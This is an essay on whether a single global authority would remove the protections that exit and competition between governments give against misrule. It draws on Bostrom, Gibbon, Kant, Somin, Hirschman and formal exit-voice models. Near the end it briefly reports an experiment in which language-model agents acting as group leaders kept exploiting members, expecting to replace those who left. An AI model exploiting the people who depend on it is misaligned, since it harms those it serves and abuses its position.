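# Exit and Competition Between Governments Under a Single Global Authority

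## The case for a global authority and the objection from exit

In political theory, exit means leaving a government's reach, or withdrawing what it depends on, instead of trying to change it. A family that emigrates uses exit, and so does an investor who moves money abroad. Voice means trying to change a government from within, by voting, complaining, protesting or organising. Exit is possible at present because the world has many jurisdictions, which are territories or domains where one government makes and enforces the rules, so people and money have somewhere else to go.

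A world government would change this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) defines world government as "all humankind united under one common political authority". It sorts the objections into three kinds: that a world government could not be established, that it is unnecessary, and that it would make the world worse. The objection from exit is of the third kind, because people would lose much of their protection against misrule (oppressive, corrupt or seriously incompetent government, including tyranny). Advocates of world government have long cited war, poverty and environmental damage as reasons for it. A more recent argument is that some inventions may be too dangerous for a world of separate governments to survive.

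How much the new body would govern matters a great deal. A global enforcement regime is any arrangement that can make every state and person obey certain rules, whether or not it governs anything else. For example, inspectors who could close any uranium plant on Earth but had no say over taxes, schools or courts would be a global enforcement regime. A single global authority is a body whose commands no state can refuse and no person can escape by moving.

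### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a possible idea or invention. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since people can draw balls but cannot put them back.

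His main example, "easy nukes", starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In reality, building a bomb required several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He supposes instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not warn his colleagues off the subject without spreading the secret. If a government banned nuclear physics, the expelled students would try to guess why, and scientists abroad would discover the method themselves. Glass, metal and batteries are so common that the government could not confiscate enough of them. Extortionists, nihilists and curious people would destroy many cities. In the more hopeful version of the story, some order survives, but without glass or electricity and under a regime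 of informants, police raids and on-the-spot executions.

In Bostrom's formal statement, if technology keeps developing, it will eventually yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". He counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15 per cent of the world's population or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the population.

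Bostrom uses "semi-anarchic default condition" to describe a world with limited preventive policing, limited global governance and diverse motives. In such a world, states cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly rejects. States also have no reliable way to solve coordination problems among themselves, especially when vital security interests are at stake. People and states have the usual range of human motives. Many act in their own interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if they suffered badly for it. The term is broader than "anarchy" in international relations, which refers to the lack of a government above states. It also covers imperfect control within states, such as the murders that still happen in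 well-run countries where murder is illegal.

He considers several solutions and rejects two as general answers. Halting invention everywhere would itself be a catastrophe. Changing human motives would help little. Halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk from technologies like "easy nukes" by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether such a weapon would need one willing user or thousands to cause the most damage.

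The first of the two remaining capacities is preventive policing that can stop any individual or small group, including people no penalty deters, from carrying out a highly illegal act. Bostrom's illustration is a population that wears cameras and microphones round the neck, with software scanning the feeds and officers on call. The second is global governance strong enough to settle the gravest conflicts between states even when each has good reason to defect. Domestic surveillance might catch a lone bomb-maker, but it wouldn't restrain two powers that each gain by striking first, and a global body that could forbid the first strike might still have no means of finding the bomb-maker. If one person could kill billions with a germ, the world would need both capacities, since any state that declined to watch its citizens would become a haven, meaning a jurisdiction where people can do something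 forbidden elsewhere or where someone pursued elsewhere is safe.

Bostrom calls it an "open question" whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) approves of leaving the question open and proposes an opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that capabilities that make ruin near-inevitable are extremely unlikely to arrive even if the semi-anarchic condition persists. He sees a continuum of positions between the two. Nielsen takes the vulnerable end seriously because people may be unable to recognize a danger until they understand the science behind it. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains under a thin inert coating. Fire would be unknown there, and would seem impossible, until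 somebody understood enough chemistry to start one that consumed everything in its path.

Bostrom's recommendation is conditional, as is his hypothesis. A reader commenting on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that critics often miss this, and says Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only given a biological black ball of the kind just described. That condition is too narrow, because Bostrom also writes that a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world would require far greater capacities for both policing and global governance.

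Bostrom also says plainly that he has examined only one side. The reason for building those capacities grows with the probability that the hypothesis is true, and he offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of arguments for and against. He grants that global governance "could reduce beneficial forms of inter-state competition and diversity" and create a world order with a "single point of failure". If a pernicious ideology or a special interest captured a world government, the regime might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way. He gives these drawbacks a few sentences, partly because he thinks they are well known. The institutions he asks for must be able to suppress the very worst dangers, such as arms races in weapons of mass destruction, but they need not make states cooperate on much else. In theory, one superpower would be enough if it were dominant enough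 to impose a scheme on everyone in an emergency.

### Gibbon on Rome, Kant on universal monarchy

Long before nuclear weapons, people disagreed about whether a ruler without rivals would be dangerous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dante argued that a universal monarch who possessed everything would want nothing more and would keep the kings beneath him at peace.

Edward Gibbon drew the opposite conclusion from the Roman Empire, the closest Europe had come to such a monarchy. In the third chapter of *The Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* (1776), he writes that once the empire fell into one man's hands, "the world became a safe and dreary prison for his enemies", who had no foreign state nearby to flee to. He contrasts this with the Europe of his own day, which was divided into independent states with similar religion, language and manners. A tyrant there, he writes,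 would feel a "gentle restraint" from the example of other rulers, the fear of censure, the advice of allies and the threat of enemies. The tyrant's victim could cross a nearby border and find safety, a new fortune, freedom to complain and perhaps a means of revenge.

Rome did not rule the whole world, and under Tiberius a Roman knight tried to flee east to Parthia. He got no further than the straits of Sicily, and the emperor saw so little danger in the attempt that he did not bother to punish him. Distance, deserts, strange languages and client kings eager to hand over a fugitive made escape about as hard as it would have been under a universal state. The same chapter also contains Gibbon's judgement that humanity was happiest between the death of Domitian in AD 96 and the accession of Commodus in 180, when this inescapable empire had good emperors. So he accepts that a government without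 neighbours can rule well, but he argues that the happiness of those years depended on one man's character, and that nothing outside the empire could help when a worse man took over.

Opponents of world government also like to quote the phrase "soulless despotism" from Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795). Kant prefers separate states, even at some risk of war, to a universal monarchy formed when one power outgrows the rest and absorbs them. He argues that laws lose force as the territory widens, and that a soulless despotism, after killing the seeds of good, finally decays into anarchy. His objection is to remoteness and weakness as much as to tyranny, and the passage does not mention subjects who cannot flee. Kant comes closer to the modern argument when he adds that a sound peace rests on a balance of forces in active rivalry.

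The phrase is misleading when quoted alone, because a few pages earlier Kant writes that reason requires states to give up their lawless freedom and form a growing state of nations that would eventually include all peoples. He considers a world republic correct in theory but settles for a looser federation because states will not accept one. The despotism he describes results from one power absorbing its neighbours, and he does not say that a world republic would end the same way.

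### The objection in six premises

The American law professor Ilya Somin sets out the modern argument at length in an essay for the Cato Institute. He favours free trade and a strong presumption of open borders, but he opposes world government because he values foot voting, which means choosing a government by moving to where it rules, and a global state would be almost impossible to escape.

Somin also doubts that a global authority is necessary. A handful of major powers produce most greenhouse gases and house most of the world's banks, and each knows that a deal among so few will collapse if it cheats. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 curbed ozone-destroying pollution without a world state. Bostrom also counts the protocol as a success, but contrasts it with decades of failure to get rid of nuclear weapons, even though both superpowers acknowledged the danger. Somin's reasoning suits harms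 that come mainly from large states, but it applies much less to "easy nukes", where any small country, or anyone living in it, could do the damage.

The case against a global authority divides into six premises:

1. The ability to leave restrains rulers.
2. Competition between governments improves them.
3. Variety among governments lets institutions learn.
4. Outside jurisdictions help to end misrule.
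5. Effective global enforcement would remove these protections.
6. No federal design would keep enough of them.

On the first point, Somin mostly shows that leaving helps those who leave. Millions of people have escaped corrupt and oppressive regimes by emigrating. People choosing where to live also have reason to study their options, because their choice decides the outcome, whereas a voter in a large election has an infinitesimal chance of changing the result. But these benefits don't in themselves restrain a ruler, who may be glad to see opponents go. Emigration restrains a ruler only if the ruler loses something when people leave.

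Jurisdictional competition, the rivalry between governments for people, capital or standing, is one source of such costs. It rewards some policies and punishes others. Somin thinks it pushes states towards better economic policy and limits how heavily they can tax and regulate. Yardstick competition doesn't require people or capital to move, because the pressure on a government comes from its citizens comparing it with others.

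The argument from learning is related to the idea of polycentric governance, in which several formally independent centres of authority adjust to one another. Somin's examples of innovators are Britain in the nineteenth century, the United States in the twentieth and, more recently, the fast-growing "Asian Tigers". Each got ahead and gave others something to copy. A world government would have no foreign governments to learn from. Other states can also help end misrule. Outside armies overthrew Nazi Germany, and the example of the West helped bring down communism in Eastern Europe. A global tyranny would face neither threat, and Somin calculates how even a small yearly chance of dictatorship adds up over a century.

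Premise 5 is nearly true by definition for a single global authority, at least as it concerns exit. People would still have a voice, but Somin expects voters who know little about their own governments to understand a world government even less. He admits that a world government might expand foot voting among its provinces by lifting the border controls that states now enforce, but notes that many governments also restrict movement within their own borders.

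The premise is much weaker when applied to an enforcement regime that bans a few technologies and leaves taxes, schools and constitutions to separate states. In reply, Somin predicts that global institutions that gain power and centralise it will tend to end up as a world government in practice, whatever people call them. A regime with a narrow mandate would also have broad effects if enforcement required extensive surveillance. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, are among those who have called for global oversight of advanced AI, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) questions how anyone would police agreed limits without a worldwide surveillance system over all uses of the technology.

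Premise 6 is stronger than anything Somin asserts. Federations often appeal to subsidiarity, the principle that a higher level of government acts only where lower levels cannot achieve the aim well enough. Somin grants that firm constitutional limits might reduce the danger, and he says federalism has kept many countries less centralised than they might have been. But he doubts that such limits last. Central power has tended to grow in the United States, Canada and Australia, and safeguards give way in emergencies, so history offers "only moderate grounds for optimism". Limits on a global authority may be even less likely to last if people write its constitution during an emergency, and *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), on the governance of AI, argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis, as the League of Nations followed the First World War and the United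 Nations the Second.

The objection might survive if some of premises 1 to 4 failed. Each describes a different protection, and losing any one of them might be serious even if the others proved worthless. If rulers ignored emigration, rival states might still topple tyrants, and if governments never copied one another, capital flight might still discipline them. But the objection needs both premises 5 and 6. If some form of global enforcement left the protections in place, or some federal design preserved enough of them, the objection would fail against that arrangement, however much exit and competition achieve today. How much is enough can also vary. Somin allows that a world government could turn out to be the only answer to some grave danger, and how much protection people should then be willing to give up depends partly on how likely a black ball is.

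## What counts as being able to leave

Premise 1 is that the ability to leave restrains rulers. But "exit" covers several acts, which vary in who can perform them and what the government loses. The economist Albert Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, applied the idea to emigrants and capital, and noted that it could extend to secession, in which a group breaks away from a larger one without moving. The table adds three more kinds.

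| Kind of exit | Who can use it | What the government loses |
|---|---|---|
| A person emigrates | Anyone with the money, papers and health to travel, and a country that will admit them | A worker, taxpayer, soldier or critic; some governments are glad to lose the critic |
| Capital moves | People and companies with financial assets; owners of land hardly at all | Investment and tax revenue, and new credit if foreign banks stop renewing loans |
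| A firm or laboratory relocates | Organisations with branches abroad, or with staff who are willing to move | Jobs, taxes and expertise, and usually control over the work itself |
| A region secedes | A concentrated population with leaders of its own, usually with the centre's consent or foreign help | Land, people and resources, all at once |
| A state leaves a treaty | Governments only | Nothing at home; the other members lose that state's contributions and its promise to comply |
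| People withdraw without moving | Almost anyone can work less; only those who can pay can switch to private schools, clinics and guards | Output and taxes, and the complaints of people who have stopped using public services |

Wealth generally moves more easily than people do. Hirschman quotes Adam Smith's observation that a landowner is necessarily a citizen of the country where the estate lies, while the owner of movable capital is "properly a citizen of the world". By Hirschman's time, the people moving capital abroad were mainly a country's own richer citizens. Owners of capital in the largest and most powerful countries tend to feel that they have nowhere else to go. A small country, however, can suffer a critical loss of money or skilled people that a large neighbour would easily absorb.

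Relocation can serve good or bad purposes. In 2019 the Central European University moved its main teaching from Budapest to Vienna after a change in Hungarian law stopped it from enrolling new students in Budapest for its American degrees. A laboratory could also relocate to keep working on a pathogen that its government had banned. A definition of exit has to cover both moves, even though the regime Bostrom describes would have to stop the laboratory's.

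Secession and treaty withdrawal are group decisions, so they can change which laws apply to people who neither moved nor agreed. When Venezuela's government left the American Convention on Human Rights in 2013, it escaped a restraint on itself, and Venezuelans could no longer bring claims under the convention to the Inter-American Court over later abuses.

A person can often leave a government's reach without withdrawing anything it depends on, or withdraw something it depends on while staying within its reach. A penniless refugee escapes the government but may take nothing it needs. A farmer who stops growing food for the state's purchasing board withdraws something valuable, but the police can still arrest him.

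### The right to leave and the power to leave

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, gives everyone "the right to leave any country, including his own". According to Utrecht University's *Article 13*, the Soviet Union, which did not let its people travel freely abroad, abstained from the vote. The Declaration contains no matching right to enter a foreign country. It includes a right to seek asylum from persecution but doesn't oblige any particular state to grant asylum. Ingolf Vogeler points out in *Types of International Borders along the U.S.-Mexico Border* that a government that locks its people in therefore breaches the Declaration, while governments that keep foreigners out act legally.

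Governments that want fewer arrivals can also weaken the right to leave. The EU Migration Law Blog's *To protect or to forget?* discusses "pullbacks", in which a country of departure stops migrants from leaving, and connects them to the European Union's policy of moving migration control beyond its borders.

The philosopher Daniel Sharp (2023), in *The Right to Emigrate*, calls a right to leave "merely formal" when emigrants have no guarantee of anywhere to go. An effective power to leave requires a destination that will admit the person, the means to get there, and a life worth having on arrival. Sharp's similar minimum is that every person should have at least one decent state they can enter, so permission to move to North Korea would not count.

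Even when a destination is willing to accept them, people who leave face three kinds of costs, according to Sharp. Exit costs include leaving behind family, friends and a familiar culture. Mobility costs come from the move itself, and include visas and fares. Entry costs come from finding work, learning a language and making new contacts. The power to leave is therefore a matter of degree. Sharp compares it to divorce, which is always hard in some way, but a spouse who can get a divorce with difficulty is in a very different position from one who can't get one at all.

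Sharp also distinguishes being able to escape a particular ruler from having many places to go. Suppose that Canada justly annexed the United States and then banned emigration. Canadians could settle anywhere from Alaska to Florida, so their freedom of movement would have grown greatly. Yet the ban seems, in one respect, just as objectionable as it would have been before the annexation. Sharp argues that people have a claim to escape those who hold unequal power over them, which a larger territory under the same rulers does not satisfy. A world state with open internal borders would resemble this enlarged Canada. Sharp takes this as some reason to prefer separate states, but allows that the benefits of a world state could outweigh it.

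An obvious objection is that emigration never frees anyone from state power as such, because emigrants only exchange one state for another. Sharp connects this objection with a remark by the philosopher Niko Kolodny and gives two replies. The first is that workers who can change jobs still need an employer, but no single employer has as much power over them as it would if they couldn't leave. The second is that some states treat people worse than others, so an emigrant can at least escape the worst. This second reply depends on there being better states to go to, so it weakens as governments become more alike.

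### Hard cases

East Germans in the 1950s could leave in practice, though they had no formal right to. Emigration to the West was illegal, but Hirschman describes a flood of it. Someone living in Leipzig in 1960 could take a train to East Berlin and cross to West Berlin by local railway, and West Germany treated those who arrived as its own citizens. In 1961 the East German government built the Berlin Wall, which blocked the crossing, although West Germany was still as willing to accept people who got there. From 1964 East Germany let pensioners visit relatives in the West. If a pensioner stayed there, the government no longer had to pay the pension, and it didn't lose a worker.

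A refugee whom every state refuses has the opposite problem. Hassan Al Kontar, a Syrian who was abroad when civil war broke out, refused to go home. In 2018 he lived for months in Kuala Lumpur's airport because he could find no country that would let him in, until Canada accepted him. *Finis terrae sed non iuribus* (2021) opens with his case and traces the legal dispute to a disagreement about what leaving is. One side treats leaving one state and entering another as a single movement, so a right to leave means little if no state has to admit the person. The other side treats them as two separate acts, each with its own rules, so a state that lets people leave has met its obligation.

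The single-movement view is better for judging how much protection exit gives. Al Kontar was outside Syria's reach only as long as Malaysian authorities chose not to send him back. Sharp makes the point with American slavery, where masters had power partly because slave catchers returned fugitives. Other states can likewise help keep a government in power by sending people back to it, even if they don't want to support it.

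In a world of 199 tyrannies and one state open to everybody, Sharp's minimum would be satisfied for anyone who could afford the journey, provided the tyrannies let people go and the open state was a decent place to live. But they could not all go. If the open state took in a million people a year, that would be about one in every 8,000 people living in the tyrannies. The philosopher G. A. Cohen described a similar case, in which ten people are in a locked room with a key that will let out only one of them. Each is free to use the key only if the others stay, so they are not free to leave as a group.

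Even a single open state would matter greatly to a hunted dissident, who needs only one refuge. Losing it would be a disaster for such people, though it would barely change migration figures. The protection would also be fragile, since one election or invasion could end it. Any measure of exit therefore has to record both whether a persecuted person can find somewhere safe and how many people could leave at the same time.

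A woman who wants to leave a closed religious community may be legally free to move to the next town. In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), Susan Moller Okin argued that people in such communities need "realistic" rights of exit. Girls in many of them get less schooling than boys, marry early, and grow up believing that women belong under male authority. Okin concluded that they are often not substantively free to leave, even when the law allows it. Money can also hold people back, since members who leave a community that owns its property in common may have to start again with nothing. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), two Hutterites sued for a share of their colony's common property after it expelled them, and the Supreme Court of Canada refused their claim.

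### Exit as the basic liberty

Some political theorists think exit requires much less than this, yet matters more than almost any other liberty. In *The Liberal Archipelago*, Kukathas describes a free society as an archipelago of competing and overlapping jurisdictions with no hierarchy among them. Groups may run themselves by illiberal rules as long as members can leave. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton, 2021), a review of the book, contrasts this with the view of Will Kymlicka, another liberal theorist, who values toleration because it serves personal autonomy and so would not tolerate a group that denied girls an education. Kukathas treats toleration as a first principle and would leave the group alone, out of respect for conscience and for the sake of peace.

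For Kukathas, then, the woman in the closed community is free to leave if nobody forces her to stay, and Okin's questions about schooling and upbringing are irrelevant. Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*, share his wish to protect conscience but think this kind of freedom is not enough to protect it, because people must also have the capabilities that leaving requires. Their position seems right as an account of what she can actually do. But somebody would have to make sure that every child in every group gets those capabilities, and an authority that could do so would have to be able to overrule the groups.

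Robert Nozick makes exit just as central in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asks the reader to imagine a world with any inhabitants they like, provided each inhabitant may leave for a world of their own imagining. A world is stable only if none of its inhabitants can imagine another lasting world they would rather live in. Nobody could exploit the inhabitants of a stable world, because anyone being exploited would leave. The real-life counterpart is his "framework for utopia", in which people set up communities of every kind, including very strict ones, and nobody may force others to join or stay.

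Nozick knew that reality falls far short of his model, because people can't create new worlds, moving is costly, and a community may keep its members ignorant of the alternatives. He wanted to ensure that children learn what else exists, a position partway to Okin's. He also wanted a central authority to enforce the right to leave, so people who move between his communities remain under that authority. Someone who believes in exit could accept a world government limited to enforcing that right, but Kukathas's archipelago has no place for a superior authority.

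Michael Otsuka, another political philosopher, uses a thought experiment about a huge archipelago of societies to test whether a real option to leave would excuse the rulers of those who stayed. According to Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality (6)* (2004), he suggests that if people had viable ways out, or had voluntarily agreed to oppressive laws, respect for their choices would require others to accept even a hierarchical society as legitimate. He does not defend any existing regime. Sharp would not go so far even if everyone could leave. In Sharp's view, people also have a right to live as equals in their own country, so being able to emigrate makes unequal power less bad but not acceptable. Sharp also holds that good institutions could make up for part of the loss of exit, which would be harder to argue if a government's legitimacy depended on people being able to leave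 it.

### Who can leave at present

No modern state has offered anything close to effortless exit. Hirschman found the closest example among small bands such as the Nambikuara of Brazil, where families joined another band if a chief was too demanding or failed to find enough food. He thought a state could not exist if its citizens could leave almost effortlessly and did so whenever they were dissatisfied. A global authority would replace the much more limited kind of exit that modern states offer.

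According to the United Nations, about 304 million people lived outside their native country in 2024. That was 3.7 per cent of the world's population, up from 2.9 per cent in 1990. These figures are a poor measure of escape from bad government, because they include people who moved for work, study or marriage. They also don't show how many other people could move but prefer to stay. For example, a Norwegian who never emigrates may be able to leave easily.

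Surveys of what people want help a little. Ray and Pugliese report in Gallup's *Desire to Move Permanently to U.S. at New Low* that 15 per cent of adults in 2025, roughly 900 million people, would ideally like to move permanently to another country. That is about three times the number of existing migrants, but the survey measures only a wish, and many of those people would not go if they could. The share was 33 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa, but also 21 per cent in the European Union and 20 per cent in the United States and Canada, so a wish to leave is weak evidence of misrule.

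Dong (2026), in *Safe pathways key to reducing risk for migrants*, an account of the latest *World Migration Report*, notes that people in richer countries have more legal routes abroad than people in poorer ones. Closing routes from poorer countries pushes many migrants onto more dangerous ones. People under the worst governments may have the greatest need to leave. Somin, in *Migration and Self-Determination*, cites a 2018 count by the monitoring group Freedom House of 2.7 billion people in 49 "not free" countries. He argues that for much of the world's population, migration is virtually the only hope of exercising any meaningful political freedom, but it doesn't follow that most of the 2.7 billion could leave.

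The UN refugee agency's *Global Trends* (2026) reports that 117.8 million people were forcibly displaced at the end of 2025, or one person in 70. About 68.7 million of them were still inside their own countries. Of the refugees and others under the agency's protection, 65 per cent were in a country next to their own, and about 70 per cent belonged to groups that had been in exile for five years or more. The agency estimated that 2.9 million refugees needed resettlement in a third country in 2025. Governments took in 81,800 through resettlement and sponsorship, less than 3 per cent of the number in need.

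Host countries can also undo an exit years later. About 1.9 million Afghan refugees went back to Afghanistan in 2025, mostly from Iran and Pakistan, after both governments tightened their policies. UNHCR judged most of these returns involuntary. Some of the refugees had lived abroad since birth.

Hardly anyone can move freely between countries, so a single global authority would take away much less than free movement, but the loss would still be serious. Almost 5.4 million people fled across a border in 2025, including about 950,000 from Sudan, and many of them could find safety only in a nearby country under a different government. Defenders of a global authority can fairly answer that many of these people were fleeing war, and that a body able to stop wars would leave fewer people needing to flee. That answer is much weaker for people fleeing persecution by their own rulers, because a global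 authority could become the persecutor.

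## How the threat of leaving restrains rulers

Albert Hirschman developed his theory of exit and voice partly to explain a failure on the Nigerian railways. In the 1960s, trucks were carrying peanuts from northern Nigeria to ports hundreds of miles away, even though trains should have been cheaper over that distance. The railway's service stayed poor despite the competition. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman argued that the trucks had made improvement less likely. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to trucks, so they no longer complained to the railway. Its managers could tolerate the lost revenue because the treasury would cover it.

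Rulers can be in the same position as those managers, since a departure that does them little harm may also remove somebody who would have pressed for change from within. Hirschman similarly argued that when the parents who care most about education move their children to private schools, the state school loses its most demanding critics. He therefore worried that easy exit would weaken voice, and he valued loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, because it keeps people inside and complaining for longer.

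Some eighteenth-century writers were more hopeful about exit, at least for money. Hirschman recounts that Montesquieu saw great promise in the bill of exchange, a written order that let a merchant pay someone in another city without sending coins. Traders could now move their wealth abroad without leaving a trace, so a king gained little by trying to seize it. Montesquieu thought this had forced rulers to govern more wisely than they might have intended. Adam Smith observed that a tax collector can easily value land but has to pry into people's private affairs to value their capital. He added that owners who dislike the prying will take their capital elsewhere, along with the jobs it supports. In 1778 the French statesman Turgot extended the argument to people, writing that America's offer of asylum to the oppressed would oblige European governments to be "just and enlightened".

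Hirschman doubted that Montesquieu's view still described the world of the 1970s. Capital sometimes fled from arbitrary rulers, as Montesquieu had hoped, but it often fled from governments that planned to tax the privileges of the rich or share the gains from growth more widely. The threat of capital flight made such reforms harder and could stop them altogether. The ability to leave may therefore restrain good policies as well as misrule.

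### A game between a citizen and a government

The political scientists William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder turned Hirschman's theory into a formal game in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (2017). It starts after a government has taken something from a citizen, such as money or a civil right, which is worth 1. The citizen then has three choices:

- She can leave. She gets E, her payoff from exit, and the government keeps the 1.
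- She can stay and put up with the loss. She gets 0, and the government keeps the 1 and also gains L, the value to it of a citizen who stays.
- She can complain, at a cost of c. If the government returns the benefit, she ends with 1 − c and the government with L. If it ignores her, she has to choose again between leaving and staying, and she has spent c either way.

The solution comes from working backwards from the citizen's last choice. She leaves only if E is above 0, since staying would give her nothing. If E is 0 or less, the government knows that she will stay whatever it does, so it ignores her and gets 1 + L rather than the L it would get by giving way. If E is above 0, she leaves if ignored, and the government gets 1. Giving way would get it L, so it gives way only if L is above 1. The government therefore gives way only when she is willing to leave and it values her staying more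 than what it took.

In each of the cases below, complaining costs her 0.2.

| Her payoff from leaving (E) | Value of her staying (L) | What happens | Her final payoff | The government's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3 | She complains and the government returns the benefit | 0.8 | 3 |
| −0.5 | 3 | She stays and says nothing | 0 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | She leaves at once, because the government would ignore her | 0.4 | 1 |
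| 0.9 | 3 | She leaves at once, although the government would have given way | 0.9 | 1 |

The citizen whose payoff from leaving is −0.5 doesn't complain, because complaining would lower her payoff by 0.2 and the government would ignore her. The government needs her, but it knows she has nowhere better to go. Every drawback of leaving that Sharp lists, from visas to the loss of family, lowers E. So does what Hirschman called "understood complexity", the comfort of knowing how to get things done in one's own odd country. People's attachment to home therefore gives a government more room to treat them badly.

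When L is 0.5, the government would rather keep what it took from the citizen than give it back so that she stays. She can still benefit from leaving, but the threat of exit doesn't restrain the government. A regime funded by oil revenue may be in this position with most of its people. The game assumes that L is always above 0, but a government that wants to drive out a minority gains when its members leave, so their ability to leave gives it no reason to treat them better.

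When E is as high as 0.9, she could force the government to back down, but she does better by leaving straight away. Clark, Golder and Golder use this to explain why rich people under repressive regimes often emigrate instead of protesting. Anyone who shares her complaint but can't leave loses a powerful ally, as Hirschman feared.

A government can also need only some of its citizens. According to Clark, Golder and Golder, Mexican governments between 1876 and 1929 preyed on the general population but were responsive to industries that used sophisticated technology, where skilled people had good alternatives. If the threat of leaving is what restrains a ruler, the benefits may go mainly to people who were already well placed.

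A government that relies on an owner's taxes may still drive the owner away if it is short-sighted. Suppose it raises the tax on the income from an asset from 20 to 50 per cent. The owner could do better elsewhere at that rate, but needs a year to move the asset. For each 100 of yearly income, the government can collect 50 once and then nothing, or go back to 20 and collect that every year. If δ is the value it puts on next year's money relative to this year's, the steady income is worth 20/(1 − δ), which is at least 50 only if δ is 0.6 or more. A ruler who expects to lose power soon may have a much lower δ, so the threat of leaving restrains such a ruler less than a secure one.

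### Restraint that leaves no trace

A government that will have to return what it takes has no reason to take it. In a longer version of the game, the government first decides whether to take the benefit, and complaints also lower its payoff. If L is 3 and the citizen can credibly threaten to leave, the government gets 3 by not taking the benefit and less than 3 by taking it and then returning it, so it leaves the benefit alone. The citizen never has to complain or leave, and she may not realise that her ability to leave protected her.

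The effect of exit is hard to measure because a country with little protest and little emigration might have a government that fears losing its people, or it might have people who can't leave and know that complaining is pointless. Studies that look only at open conflicts between citizens and governments will miss many of the cases where exit worked best.

Uncertainty can also protect people who couldn't really leave. If the government can't tell who would go, a citizen with no good alternative can complain as though she had one. With L at 3, the government does better by giving way whenever it thinks the chance she would leave is above one in three. A single global authority would end this uncertainty, since everyone would know that nobody could emigrate.

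But the result doesn't prove that people need foreign countries to have influence. Clark, Golder and Golder define exit broadly enough to include voting against the incumbent, abstaining, working less and switching to a private school. By that definition, citizens of a democratic world state could still exit by voting for another party. Under a world dictatorship they would have far fewer exits, perhaps only working less or refusing to cooperate. The game therefore supports the claim that rulers respond to people who can deny them something they want, by emigrating or in other ways, which is a narrower claim than the one the objection to a global authority depends on.

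### Large groups and long lock-ins

A person's departure may matter less to a ruler as the number of subjects grows. In *The Delegation Dilemma*, Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026) study this with a model of groups whose members share costs and hand their decisions to a self-interested leader. In the simplest version, all m members, including the leader, equally share a fixed total cost, K. The leader can gain d in each round by exploiting a member. The member cannot leave until a lock-in period of t rounds is over, and then has a probability α of noticing and leaving. The game continues for another round with probability δ.

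Losing one member hurts the leader only by raising everybody else's share of the cost. In a group of two, a departure doubles the leader's share. In a group of 21 with a fixed cost of 100, the leader's share rises from 4.76 to 5. The fear of losing a member is enough to stop a leader from exploiting one only if

m(m − 1) ≤ αKδᵗ / (d(1 − δᵗ)).

Suppose α is 0.5, K is 100, δ is 0.9, d is 1 and the lock-in lasts one round. In a group of 21, exploiting a member gains the leader 1 but creates an even chance of losing 0.24 in every later round. The expected loss is about 1.07, so the leader does better by not exploiting anyone. In a group of 22, the expected loss drops to about 0.97, so the leader does better by exploiting. If the lock-in lasts ten rounds, the leader can take far more before anyone leaves, and exit protects only groups of five or fewer. If nobody can ever leave, α is 0 and exit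 protects no group, not even one with a leader and a single follower.

Leaders are hardest to deter when they exploit one person at a time. Exploiting several members benefits the leader more, but it also risks driving several away, and each further departure from a shrinking group harms the leader at least as much as the one before. A ruler would have little to fear from losing a few hundred persecuted dissidents, but might lose a large part of the population by mistreating everybody.

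These numbers don't carry over directly to countries. The limit on size arises because members matter to the leader only by sharing a fixed cost. States also tax people, and a state loses about the same revenue when an engineer emigrates whether it has 5 million people or 50 million. A large state may therefore have as much reason as a small one to worry about losing any particular taxpayer. The model fits better where rulers care about the strength of the state as a whole, since one departure hardly changes that.

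Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also caution that leaders will not necessarily exploit groups larger than the limit. Audits, legal penalties, concern for reputation or members leaving together could still restrain them. But the threat of leaving restrains a leader much less if the leader can find replacements. When the researchers had groups of 30 language-model agents play a version of the game, exploited members always left at the next opportunity, but leaders kept exploiting people, and some said they expected to recover the members they had lost.

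A single global authority would govern everyone, and nobody could leave it, so restraining it would depend entirely on substitutes for exit, such as courts and auditors. Many of these substitutes already exist in well-run countries, where they protect people who never think of emigrating. But someone has to be able to enforce a court's judgment against the ruler, and under a single supreme authority the enforcer would have to be part of that authority.

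### People with no way out

Being trapped may also give people strength against their rulers, though so far it has looked only like a weakness. The argument starts from how large numbers of people come to act together, which Clark, Golder and Golder set aside. Protest is risky for the first few people and much safer once thousands have joined. People who cannot escape individually have more reason to take that risk, and more reason to think that their neighbours will take it too.

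The political scientist Luis Medina imagines a dictator wondering whether he can safely raise the price of water fivefold. Nobody can stop drinking water, and few people can move somewhere cheaper, so the increase affects everyone at once and each person can guess that the others are just as angry. If people could easily buy water elsewhere, many would do so, and a protest might never begin. People who stay put also form friendships and local organisations, which make it easier to gather people to protest later.

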